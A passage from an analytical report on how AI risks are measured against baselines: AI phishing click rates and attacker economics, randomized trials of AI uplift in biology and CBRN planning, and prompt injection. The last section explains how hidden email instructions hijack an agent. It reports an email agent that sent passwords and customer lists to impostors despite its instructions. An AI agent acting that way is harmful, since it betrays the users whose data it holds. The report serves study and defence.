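| AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human red team | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |
| AI ÷ human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

The "55%" is the difference between the AI emails doing 31% worse than the red team's in 2023 and 24% better in 2025. The AI emails fooled a slightly smaller share of people in 2025 than in 2023. They overtook the red team's emails because the share of people those fooled nearly halved.

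The interpretation depends on why the human rate fell. If users had become harder to fool and the red team was as skilled as before, then an AI whose rate held steady had improved, and comparing the two on the same date is the fair way to show it. If the red team had become less inventive or put in less effort, the baseline had weakened and the AI may not have improved. We can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is right. Security Buzz's *AI Phishing Agents Now Outsmart Human Red Teams* adds that the 2023 test gave both sides a single prompt, while the later ones used AI agents that Hoxhunt had been refining, so the first column describes a different kind of system.

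In March 2025, AI-written phishing drew about five more clicks per thousand emails than human-written phishing. Hoxhunt's *AI phishing attacks now 24% more effective than humans* cites more than 50,000 simulated attacks, far more data than the university trial had. The result also suits Hoxhunt, whose report says that training like its own still works against AI while ordinary compliance training falls short.

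Click rates range from about 2% among Hoxhunt's users to 54% among students and university staff who had signed up to receive emails. The ratio of AI to human click rates varies much less when the human baseline is strong. It was 0.79 in IBM's test, between 0.69 and 1.24 in Hoxhunt's, and 1.0 in the university trial. Only the comparison with spam gives a ratio near 4.5. All of these tests used models from early 2025 or before, and today's far more capable models may do better. The tests also count only people who click on links in emails, which leaves out messages meant to fool an AI agent and phishing links inside an assistant's answers.

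*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026) used a third kind of baseline. It compared AI-written spear phishing with real phishing emails from the database of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. Each participant saw three phishing emails of one kind and two harmless ones. The study measured how suspicious the emails seemed instead of counting clicks, because attacking real targets would have raised serious ethical problems. This baseline is more realistic than an expert's exercise because criminals actually sent the emails. But it leaves out phishing emails that nobody recognised, so it may be weaker than the best work of human criminals.

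### What equal click rates leave out

An attacker who wants money gains from sending a message only if the expected return exceeds the cost. If p is the chance that the message leads to a payoff, V is the value of the target to the attacker and c is the cost of the attempt, the condition is

p × V > c, or equivalently V > c ÷ p

The break-even value of a target is c ÷ p, the cost of an attempt divided by its success rate, and targets worth less than that are not worth attacking. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt that costs $10 pays only against targets worth more than $1,000. If the cost drops to $0.10, the break-even value drops to $10.

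Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 50 would yield more than $1,000 each and 6,000 would yield more than $10. The cheaper method raises the number of people worth attacking from 50 to 6,000. If the attacker tries each of them once and 1% of attempts succeed, the expected number of victims rises from 0.5 to 60. Click rates would not reveal this increase because the success rate is the same for both methods.

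Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft used this kind of reasoning well before chatbots existed to explain why most possible attacks never happen. Security advice often assumes that an attacker will find the weakest link, yet most internet users get through a year unharmed. Their *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) answers that someone who attacks people en masse has to profit on average, so a trick that works once may lose money across a population. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

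Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks into two classes. A scalable attack takes nearly the same effort however many people it reaches, whereas a targeted attack takes effort for each victim. Targeted attackers therefore reach far fewer people and must compensate by choosing victims worth much more than average. That works only if wealth is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can see who they are. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) concluded that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense.

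AI threatens this protection by making targeted attacks more like scalable ones. When Heiding and colleagues did the tool's work by hand for four targets, they needed about 23 minutes to research each person and another 10 to write the email. The tool did both for about four cents per person, and its research was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. At that price, profiles and emails for a million people would cost about $40,000, while the research alone would take a person about 390,000 hours. But no tool can look up a dog's name that nobody has mentioned online, and a public profile doesn't usually show how much money someone has in the bank.

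Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136 and that, in their middle scenario, 2.35% of clicks earn money. They valued the attacker's time at either the average US wage ($34.55 an hour) or the world average ($2.25). Dividing the cost of each method by its chance of success gives the break-even values below. The second row is an addition to their model.

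| Method | Time per recipient | Break-even, US wage | Break-even, world wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert, new email for each person | 30 minutes | $1,357 | $89 |
| Expert, one email shared by 24 people | 1¼ minutes | $57 | $4.50 |
| AI alone | 1 minute | $50 | $7 |
| AI with human help | 4.4 minutes | $196 | $16 |

Under the paper's own assumptions (every row except the second), an expert paid US wages loses money on a $136 target and an expert paid world wages makes a small profit, while AI alone is profitable at either wage. The paper estimates that profits increase by up to 50 times for large groups of targets.

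The second row also depends heavily on the human baseline. In the trial, the whole group received the same expert-written email, but the economic model counts 30 minutes of work for each recipient. If that half hour is divided among the 24 recipients, the expert costs about as much as the AI. The model similarly counts 15 minutes for each copy of a generic spam message, which a spammer can duplicate at almost no cost.

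The shared email in Heiding and colleagues' study worked because its recipients were all at universities and might want a research job. The researchers expected it to do badly with a larger and more varied audience. AI's cost advantage is therefore greatest when the targets have little in common. For one company or one campus, a good email that suits everybody may already be nearly as cheap.

Some of the other inputs are guesses. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to money, so they borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. Building the tool would cost about $16,000 in a programmer's time. An attacker would recover that after about 2,800 targets at the highest rate and about 46,000 at the lowest. They left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledged that this probably makes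 their profit estimates too high.

### Whether writing was ever the bottleneck

A sceptic would start with that omission. A phishing email has to get past a filter before anyone can click on it. The victim then has to hand over something useful, and the criminal may still face multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. Finally, the criminal has to move the money somewhere the bank cannot recover it, often using money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. If one of these later stages is already at capacity, cheaper text adds little risk.

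Suppose a gang's money mules can handle 50 thefts a month, and the gang already has access to 50 accounts a month. If AI lets it write ten times as many convincing emails, the gang saves on writing but still completes 50 thefts a month, so no additional people lose money.

Even without a hard limit, costs at later stages weaken the effect of cheap text. If each successful theft costs the criminal a further k to cash out, the condition becomes V > c ÷ p + k. With k at $200 and a success rate of 1%, cutting the cost of an email a hundredfold, from $10 to $0.10, lowers the break-even value less than sixfold, from $1,200 to $210.

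There is evidence that the later stages matter. The university trial mostly avoided filters, because the researchers toned down the control email until the email programs they tested accepted it, and sent their emails in batches of ten. When they tested language models as filters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI-written emails from the trial, while GPT-4o caught only 15% of them. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included just 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show that an email provider could rely on it. As for stolen passwords, Microsoft reports that modern multifactor authentication cuts the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%. It has also identified regional centres used by gangs specialising in hijacked business email to recruit money mules and launder money, work that a language model does not do for them.

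Predictions of attacks have failed before. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 industrial control devices connected to the internet. Researchers had warned for nearly a decade that such devices were in grave danger, and the number of vulnerable ones had kept growing, but the predicted attacks had not yet happened.

A bottleneck can widen, however, because higher profits from email can pay for more mules, and criminals already sell one another ways around the technical barriers. Microsoft describes one subscription service, Tycoon2FA, that generated tens of millions of phishing emails, and warns that criminals are combining better messages with tools for bypassing multifactor authentication. Some attackers also want information rather than money, like the hackers who used spear phishing in 2016 to get into the email of John Podesta,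 the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. These attackers don't need mules, and the effort of finding and deceiving the right person matters much more to them.

### What official loss figures show

If writing had been the main limit on phishing, reports of it should have risen as chatbots spread. Heiding and colleagues count about 115,000 phishing complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2019 and about 300,000 in 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 191,561, about a third lower than in 2023.

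This fits the sceptic's account, but it is weak evidence. People seldom report an email they ignored, and victims who never work out how the thief got in cannot report phishing, so better phishing could reduce the number of complaints. Fraud may also have moved to other channels. *CrowdStrike Security Report* (Crouse, 2025) reported that phishing had become less common in 2024 as attackers turned to phone calls and to deceiving help desks. Microsoft's figures are mixed. Phishing's share of the break-ins that its incident response team investigated fell from 8% to 6% in a year, but phishing made up 35% of the initial access methods that another Microsoft team observed.

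Losses, unlike phishing complaints, have grown quickly. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* gives IC3's totals for all internet crime as $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints in 2024 and $20.9 billion from 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. The average loss per complaint rose from about $19,300 to $20,700. Under the break-even model, we would expect many new victims with less to lose, which would lower the average. These totals show no sign of that, though people who lose $20 may not report it to the FBI.

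IC3's list of the ten costliest crimes of 2025 understates the importance of phishing because it classifies crimes by how they end. Phishing is not on the list, whose tenth entry was credit card and check fraud at $282 million. But business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated business account to divert payments, came second at $3 billion, and Microsoft notes that it typically begins with phishing or guessed passwords.

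In 2025 IC3 also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls this figure "a floor, not a ceiling". Losses from fraud that involved AI were probably at least this high, since victims can mention AI only if they notice it. But the losses that AI added could be lower, because some of those fraudsters would have robbed the same people with messages they wrote themselves.

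The same problem affects a count from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*, attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025, and the attackers mostly used AI to improve methods they already had. If a gang carried out 100 attacks without AI in 2024 and 100 with AI in 2025, the count would rise by 100 even though the gang attacked no more often.

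## Internet search as the baseline for help with biology

Unlike most phishing studies, which compare AI's writing with a person's, studies of help with biology compare people who have AI with people who don't. They do this because the worry is that a chatbot could enable someone to make a biological weapon who otherwise couldn't. To measure how much a chatbot adds to a search engine, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. The control group has only the internet, and the other group also has an AI system. Because the assignment is random, a difference in success rates too large to be luck must come from the AI.

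Early demonstrations had no control group. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave people without scientific training information that could be used for research or to cause harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the exercise among the forerunners of today's trials and notes that it lacked a comparison. The exercise showed what chatbots would tell a beginner, but it could not show uplift because no second class looked for the same information with a search engine. That class might have found everything the chatbots supplied, or almost nothing.

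Two studies from 2024 compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model. The research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to one condition or the other, asked them to plan a biological attack, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made. Both studies are now dated, with RAND's models going back to the summer of 2023. RAND's 15 teams could also have revealed only a very large effect, and participants in both studies did only written tasks.

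### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran this comparison in a working laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the team used firewalls to block every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results.

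The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a statement of each task's goal, but no protocols or teacher. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than what their public versions would have allowed.

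The team had registered its main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

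The gap in the last row is between four people and five, and none of the gaps in the table is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture (80% against 63%). This is weaker evidence, because the people who stayed may differ between the groups.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided after collecting the data to fit a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35).

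The clearest sign that AI helped was in partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. In a further model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The results at the 22 steps are not independent, because the same people took the steps in sequence and someone who starts well is counted at several of them. Still, the internet-only group would probably not have trailed so consistently if AI had been useless.

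### The ratio in percentage points

The absolute gain from a 1.42-fold improvement depends on how many people succeed without AI. The table applies the estimate and both ends of its interval to the control group's success rates.

| Success with internet only | At 0.74 | At 1.42 | At 2.62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | −2 points | +3 points | +11 points |
| 12% | −3 points | +5 points | +19 points |
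| 18% | −5 points | +8 points | +29 points |
| 55% | −14 points | +23 points | impossible |

The last cell is impossible because 2.62 times 55% is more than 100%. A ratio estimated across several tasks can't hold for all of them, and it fails first on tasks that beginners already do well. For the full core sequence, where 6.6% of the controls succeeded, the separate ratio estimate of 1.32 means about two extra successes per hundred novices, with an interval from two fewer to nine more.

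This result does not rule out uplift from AI. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A very large effect is also hard to reconcile with the data. The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the controls and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%. That is a gap of 15 points, while the top of the trial's interval for the difference is about 9 points. But their forecast implies a ratio of 2.25, which is just inside the interval for the ratio. Both groups finished less often than predicted, so the trial is strong evidence against the difference the forecasters expected but only weak evidence against the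 ratio.

### Bad hands or bad advice

One explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is consistent with this explanation. The cloning figures also seem to support it at first. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for that task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so the difficulty seemed to be in the hands-on work.

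Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Choosing the materials was a purely computational problem, which a language model ought to help with, but the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

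The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues recognise. People who chose the wrong materials might have failed in the lab anyway, and those who chose well may have been more careful in everything. Better advice from newer models is also not equivalent to a trial result, because someone still has to ask for the advice, believe it and carry it out. But the reanalysis makes it much harder to treat the Active Site result as a lasting fact about beginners, because part of it was due to the models available that summer.

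SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out the reanalysis with RAND, has also criticised the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together routine skills, which a person can learn in weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. They point to the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and to high-school students who do competent laboratory work. The trial's cell culture results support their argument, since 55% of the controls mastered the task without a teacher, far more than the planners expected. The results on the other core tasks support it less, because fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded. Most people who earn a biology degree also have an instructor on hand, which neither group had.

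### The same models on questions instead of benches

Another trial from the same period used an internet-only control group and many of the same models, and found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

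That number is an odds ratio, in which the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of 12 points that made it roughly three and a half times as high. The uplift is still far larger than anything in the laboratory trial. The difference in tasks can explain this contrast, because a participant can copy a test answer from the screen but in a laboratory still has to carry out the work after getting the answer. Newer models can't explain it, since both trials relied on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series.

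The novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On one molecular biology test they scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. Some of them evidently overruled good answers or asked poor questions. This kind of trial measures a model and its user together, so the result can rise as users improve even if the model stays the same.

A long virology problem was the only test on which AI gave no advantage. Controls scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants with a reading task instead of a search. If so, part of AI's usual advantage over the internet lies in finding the right source. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions and some models refused to help.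 But it does suggest that a control group given a good reading list would be a stronger baseline than one given only internet search.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI outscored these experts on three of the four tests where the comparison was possible. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores are a low estimate of what an expert can do.

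### Ten people at Los Alamos

A small pilot shows how much the choice of task matters. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a harmless protein over three days. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about half the time.

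The second attempts are harder to interpret. The paper gives final totals of four out of five with AI and three out of five without, but its description of the second attempts adds up to only two out of five without AI. An expert also helped whenever someone was stuck, so the baseline was the internet plus a little tutoring.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy and that a good task is one almost no control can complete. Otherwise, AI has no room to improve on the controls' results. Active Site had the opposite problem, with a core sequence so hard that almost nobody completed it with or without AI. A task gives the most information when beginners usually fail with only the internet but often succeed with useful help. Nobody knows in advance which tasks those are, and Active Site's planners overestimated the controls' success on the core sequence almost threefold.

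### Whether experts matter more

The Active Site, Scale AI and Los Alamos trials measured uplift only in beginners. Gupta and colleagues give the usual reason for leaving experts out, which is that safety frameworks focus mostly on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and experts could already plan an attack without the model.

A small relative improvement for someone who is close to succeeding can add more danger than a large one for someone who is far from it. Suppose AI doubles a beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and raises an expert's from 20% to 30%. The expert's chance grows by a factor of only 1.5, but AI adds a hundred successes per thousand expert attempts and only one per thousand beginner attempts. Beginners could still account for most of the added risk if there are enough of them, but a trial of beginners can't replace a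 trial of experts.

Internet search is a stronger baseline for experts than for novices. An expert knows what to look for and can spot a wrong answer, so search alone gets an expert further and leaves less for AI to add. But the same skills can also help an expert get more out of AI. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes only that uplift may depend on the user's existing expertise, and that specialists in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge.

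Anthropic has run trials with experts on a virology protocol and on a catastrophic scenario, which it describes in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanies the model's release). According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in the virology protocol. The average had been 6.6 with the previous model, Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the one before that, Opus 4.5. The improvement is therefore 2.3 errors if the baseline is Opus 4.6, but 1.3 if it is the older Opus 4.5. Nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol, and in the second trial the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

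By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that a later model, Mythos 5, did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. In an outside review of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. The company's assessment therefore now depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. The reviewers urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants, which are the only kind that can measure uplift in people.

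### Amazon's threshold, fixed in advance

Many of the studies so far leave open how much uplift would be enough to worry about. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, set that threshold before collecting any data. Their study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and was much larger than its predecessors, with 527 red teams, each a single participant playing an attacker. In every domain except nuclear, participants needed some relevant college coursework but could not have completed a degree in the subject.

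One group in the study spent six hours writing a plan with only a traditional search engine, then returned on a second day to spend four hours revising it with an unreleased AI model. Another group planned with only the search engine and did not return. A third had the model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the other groups' first-day plans shows whether AI helps people plan from scratch, and comparing the first group's two versions shows whether it helps them revise. Specialists who did not know which plans involved AI scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, among other things.

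To count as "material uplift", an improvement on some measure had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures, and it had to cover at least a tenth of the scale, such as 10 percentage points on an estimated probability. Both conditions had to hold for planning from scratch and for revising. The correction matters because the study had so many measures. With 50 independent measures and no real effect, an uncorrected test at the usual 5% level would still flag two or three. Fixing the size in advance stops a developer from seeing a 12-point rise and then deciding that only 15 points would have been serious.

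Only the radiological domain met the rule. In the chemical domain, AI improved revised plans on some operational measures but had no effect on the technical ones. Biology showed the least sign of uplift.

The study's specialists also rated the model's instruction without comparing it to search, and judged it as good as an expert teacher's in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. Anyone who had looked only at the model's output would have called the two domains equally dangerous, because the difference between them appeared only in the comparison with the control group.

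On its own, the comparison for revised plans would probably overstate uplift, because nobody revised a plan without AI. The returning group's improvement reflects both the model's help and the benefit of four more hours and a second look. The rule limits this problem by also requiring uplift in plans written from scratch, where both groups had one day.

In a further test, Gupta and colleagues used history as the baseline, asking whether plans made with AI were at least as likely to end in the use of a weapon as known plots had been. Of 89 known biological plots, 23 (26%) had ended in a weapon being used, compared with 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%). The specialists put the chance at about 7% for the biological plans made with AI and 23% for the radiological ones, so only the radiological plans exceeded their threshold. This result depends heavily on the baseline, because the radiological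 plans would also have fallen short of the biological threshold of 26%.

Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters and ran the tests again. The revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### What weakens an internet-only control group

Internet search has changed since researchers settled on it as the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that search engines now include AI features and that AI writes a growing share of the pages they find. To keep AI out of the control group's searches, Active Site used firewalls, and Zhang and colleagues had participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. Neither method removes ordinary web pages that a language model wrote.

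AI summaries in search results contaminate a pre-AI baseline, but they belong in the baseline when a developer is deciding whether to release one more model. Some developers have avoided the problem by fixing the baseline at a past date and giving control groups only the online resources of 2023. The drawback is that these groups search a version of the internet that hardly anyone still uses.

People in the control group can also break the rules by using AI. *STREAM* points out that they can easily open a chatbot at home, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet and 30% with AI. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI as effectively as the AI group, the control group's success rate rises to 15%. The measured gap then shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.

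Controls using AI can't account for the Active Site result. Only 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI to help them study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. People may under-report, but even if a quarter of the controls had used AI, that could only have shrunk a real advantage for the AI group, which was slightly behind on the main measure. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the platform logged every use of its own models but not what people did elsewhere. Most people who took the written tests were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

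The trial also gave the volunteers less reason to try hard than a real attacker would have. An attacker may work for months, study at night and ask other people for help, all of which Active Site forbade. An attacker also has to find premises, equipment and materials without attracting attention, whereas Active Site supplied them. The weaker motivation and the restrictions make success less likely than in real life, the supplied resources make it more likely, and no one has measured the net effect. These differences apply to both groups, so they matter less for the comparison between groups than for each group's success rate.

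The studies also differed in their safeguards. Active Site's participants had models without classifiers. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study had safeguards, yet about 90% of the participants given AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

Even a perfect trial would not measure the number of attempts, and forecasters seem to allow for this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

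### Trials slower than the models they test

Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. The team gave participants two more models as they came out, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead recommends fixing the version so that everyone knows what the trial tested. The result then clearly applies to one model, though people may have stopped using it. Adding models during a trial makes it harder to tell which of them the result applies to. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session.

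The same 33 guidelines treat a single trial as evidence about the model, users and task it tested, not about AI in general. For new claims, they set the threshold for statistical significance at a p-value of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which the cell culture result among regular attenders (0.025) would not meet. According to the guidelines, developers and governments also use "uplift" inconsistently. OpenAI, for instance, has used the word for the change from one model version to the next, which makes the baseline its own earlier model instead of the internet.

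An organiser of the Active Site trial drew practical lessons from it in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so a trial for every model is unrealistic. The organiser proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to show how far developers can trust the quick automated tests they run in between. This works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it fails for releases that nobody can reverse. It also fails where a few months of misuse would be intolerable.

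Trials like this one are limited more by a shortage of people who can run them than by money. This one took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is between the post's figures for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an additional model in the same trial is cheap. Trials with experts will be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

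The post also cautions that trials may understate what a model can do, since participants need time to learn to use it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failing experiment might have helped the models diagnose it. But participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would not have shown the models' full ability.

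Filters for dangerous biological requests take months to build and refine, so a company that starts work on them only when a trial finds large uplift will have to release its models without filters or delay the release.

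## Deceived employees and older software flaws as baselines for prompt injection

In the biology trials, the person who might do harm was the one using the AI, but in prompt injection the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as browsing or sending email, on a user's behalf) reads, and the agent follows them. Security specialists compare this with two older problems, employees who believe a fraudster's story and SQL injection, a flaw in how websites send commands to databases. The comparisons set different expectations because programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, but no one has found a way to stop people from being deceived.

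### How outside content becomes an instruction

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the morning's email.

1. The software around the language model assembles one long text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of the tools the model can use and the user's request.
2. The model's output calls for the tool that opens the inbox. The software fetches the emails and adds them to the same text.
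3. The model predicts what should come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from everything in the text. If a stranger's email contains a passage worded as an instruction, the model may continue as though the user had written it.
4. The output now calls for another tool, such as the one that sends email, and the software runs it with the user's permissions.
5. The result goes back into the text and the cycle repeats until the model produces its summary, which may not mention the extra step.

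The developer can label the emails as outside material and train the model to give such material less authority. Both measures make step 3 go wrong less often. But the label can't guarantee that step 3 goes right, because the label is also text that the model weighs along with the rest.

### The contrast with SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In the classic flaw, a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database a command with blanks and the database treats whatever fills them as data, even if it looks like a command.

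A programmer who took prompt injection for another flaw like SQL injection would look for an equivalent of the parameterised query and filter out suspicious text in the meantime. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous and points out that a language model does not distinguish between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete cure. Filters for known phrasings don't solve the problem, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

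David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable", and therefore advises limiting the system in ways that do not depend on a model's judgement and logging what the system does. While a model is processing text from an outside party, it should have only that party's privileges. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

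SQL injection can be fixed, but better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Attackers were already using the flaw in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course and that it will have no fix.

### The comparison with a deceived employee

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) starts from the other baseline, the deceived employee. Early attacks could be as simple as an instruction planted in a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore those, attackers turned to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing. To catch this kind of attack, a filter would have to recognise a lie,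 often without the necessary context.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employer expects some lies to succeed, so it caps refunds and has other systems flag suspicious messages. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard that detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

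The comparison fails because employees can more easily tell who is speaking. A recruiter who finds a note in a CV ordering the reader to approve the candidate knows that the candidate wrote it. A model has to infer this from the text, and the note may be readable by software but invisible to people. Employees also know their colleagues' habits. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the data security company Varonis tested an email agent on four simulated attacks. The agent recognized a malicious request for access to a Google account. But it sent passwords and a list of 247 business customers to outsiders posing as colleagues, even when its standing instructions told it to verify identities first. Varonis concluded that agents are better than people at spotting technical fakes and worse at judging people, although it didn't test any employees.

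Both comparisons lead to much the same advice, which is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. They differ more in what they imply about future models. If agents fail because they misjudge whom to trust, more capable models should fail less, and OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person. If agents fail because nothing inside a model separates instructions from data, better judgement reduces failures but cannot eliminate them. People can't eliminate them either, so the lack of a complete fix does not by itself make an agent riskier than the employee it replaced, and someone would have to measure both to find out whether it is.

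### People and agents on the same web pages

Instructions that people can't see are a poor way to compare people with AI agents. Dark patterns, which are web designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, can be used to test both. An example is a paid extra with its box already ticked. Two studies from 2025 tested people and agents on the same dark patterns and came to opposite conclusions.

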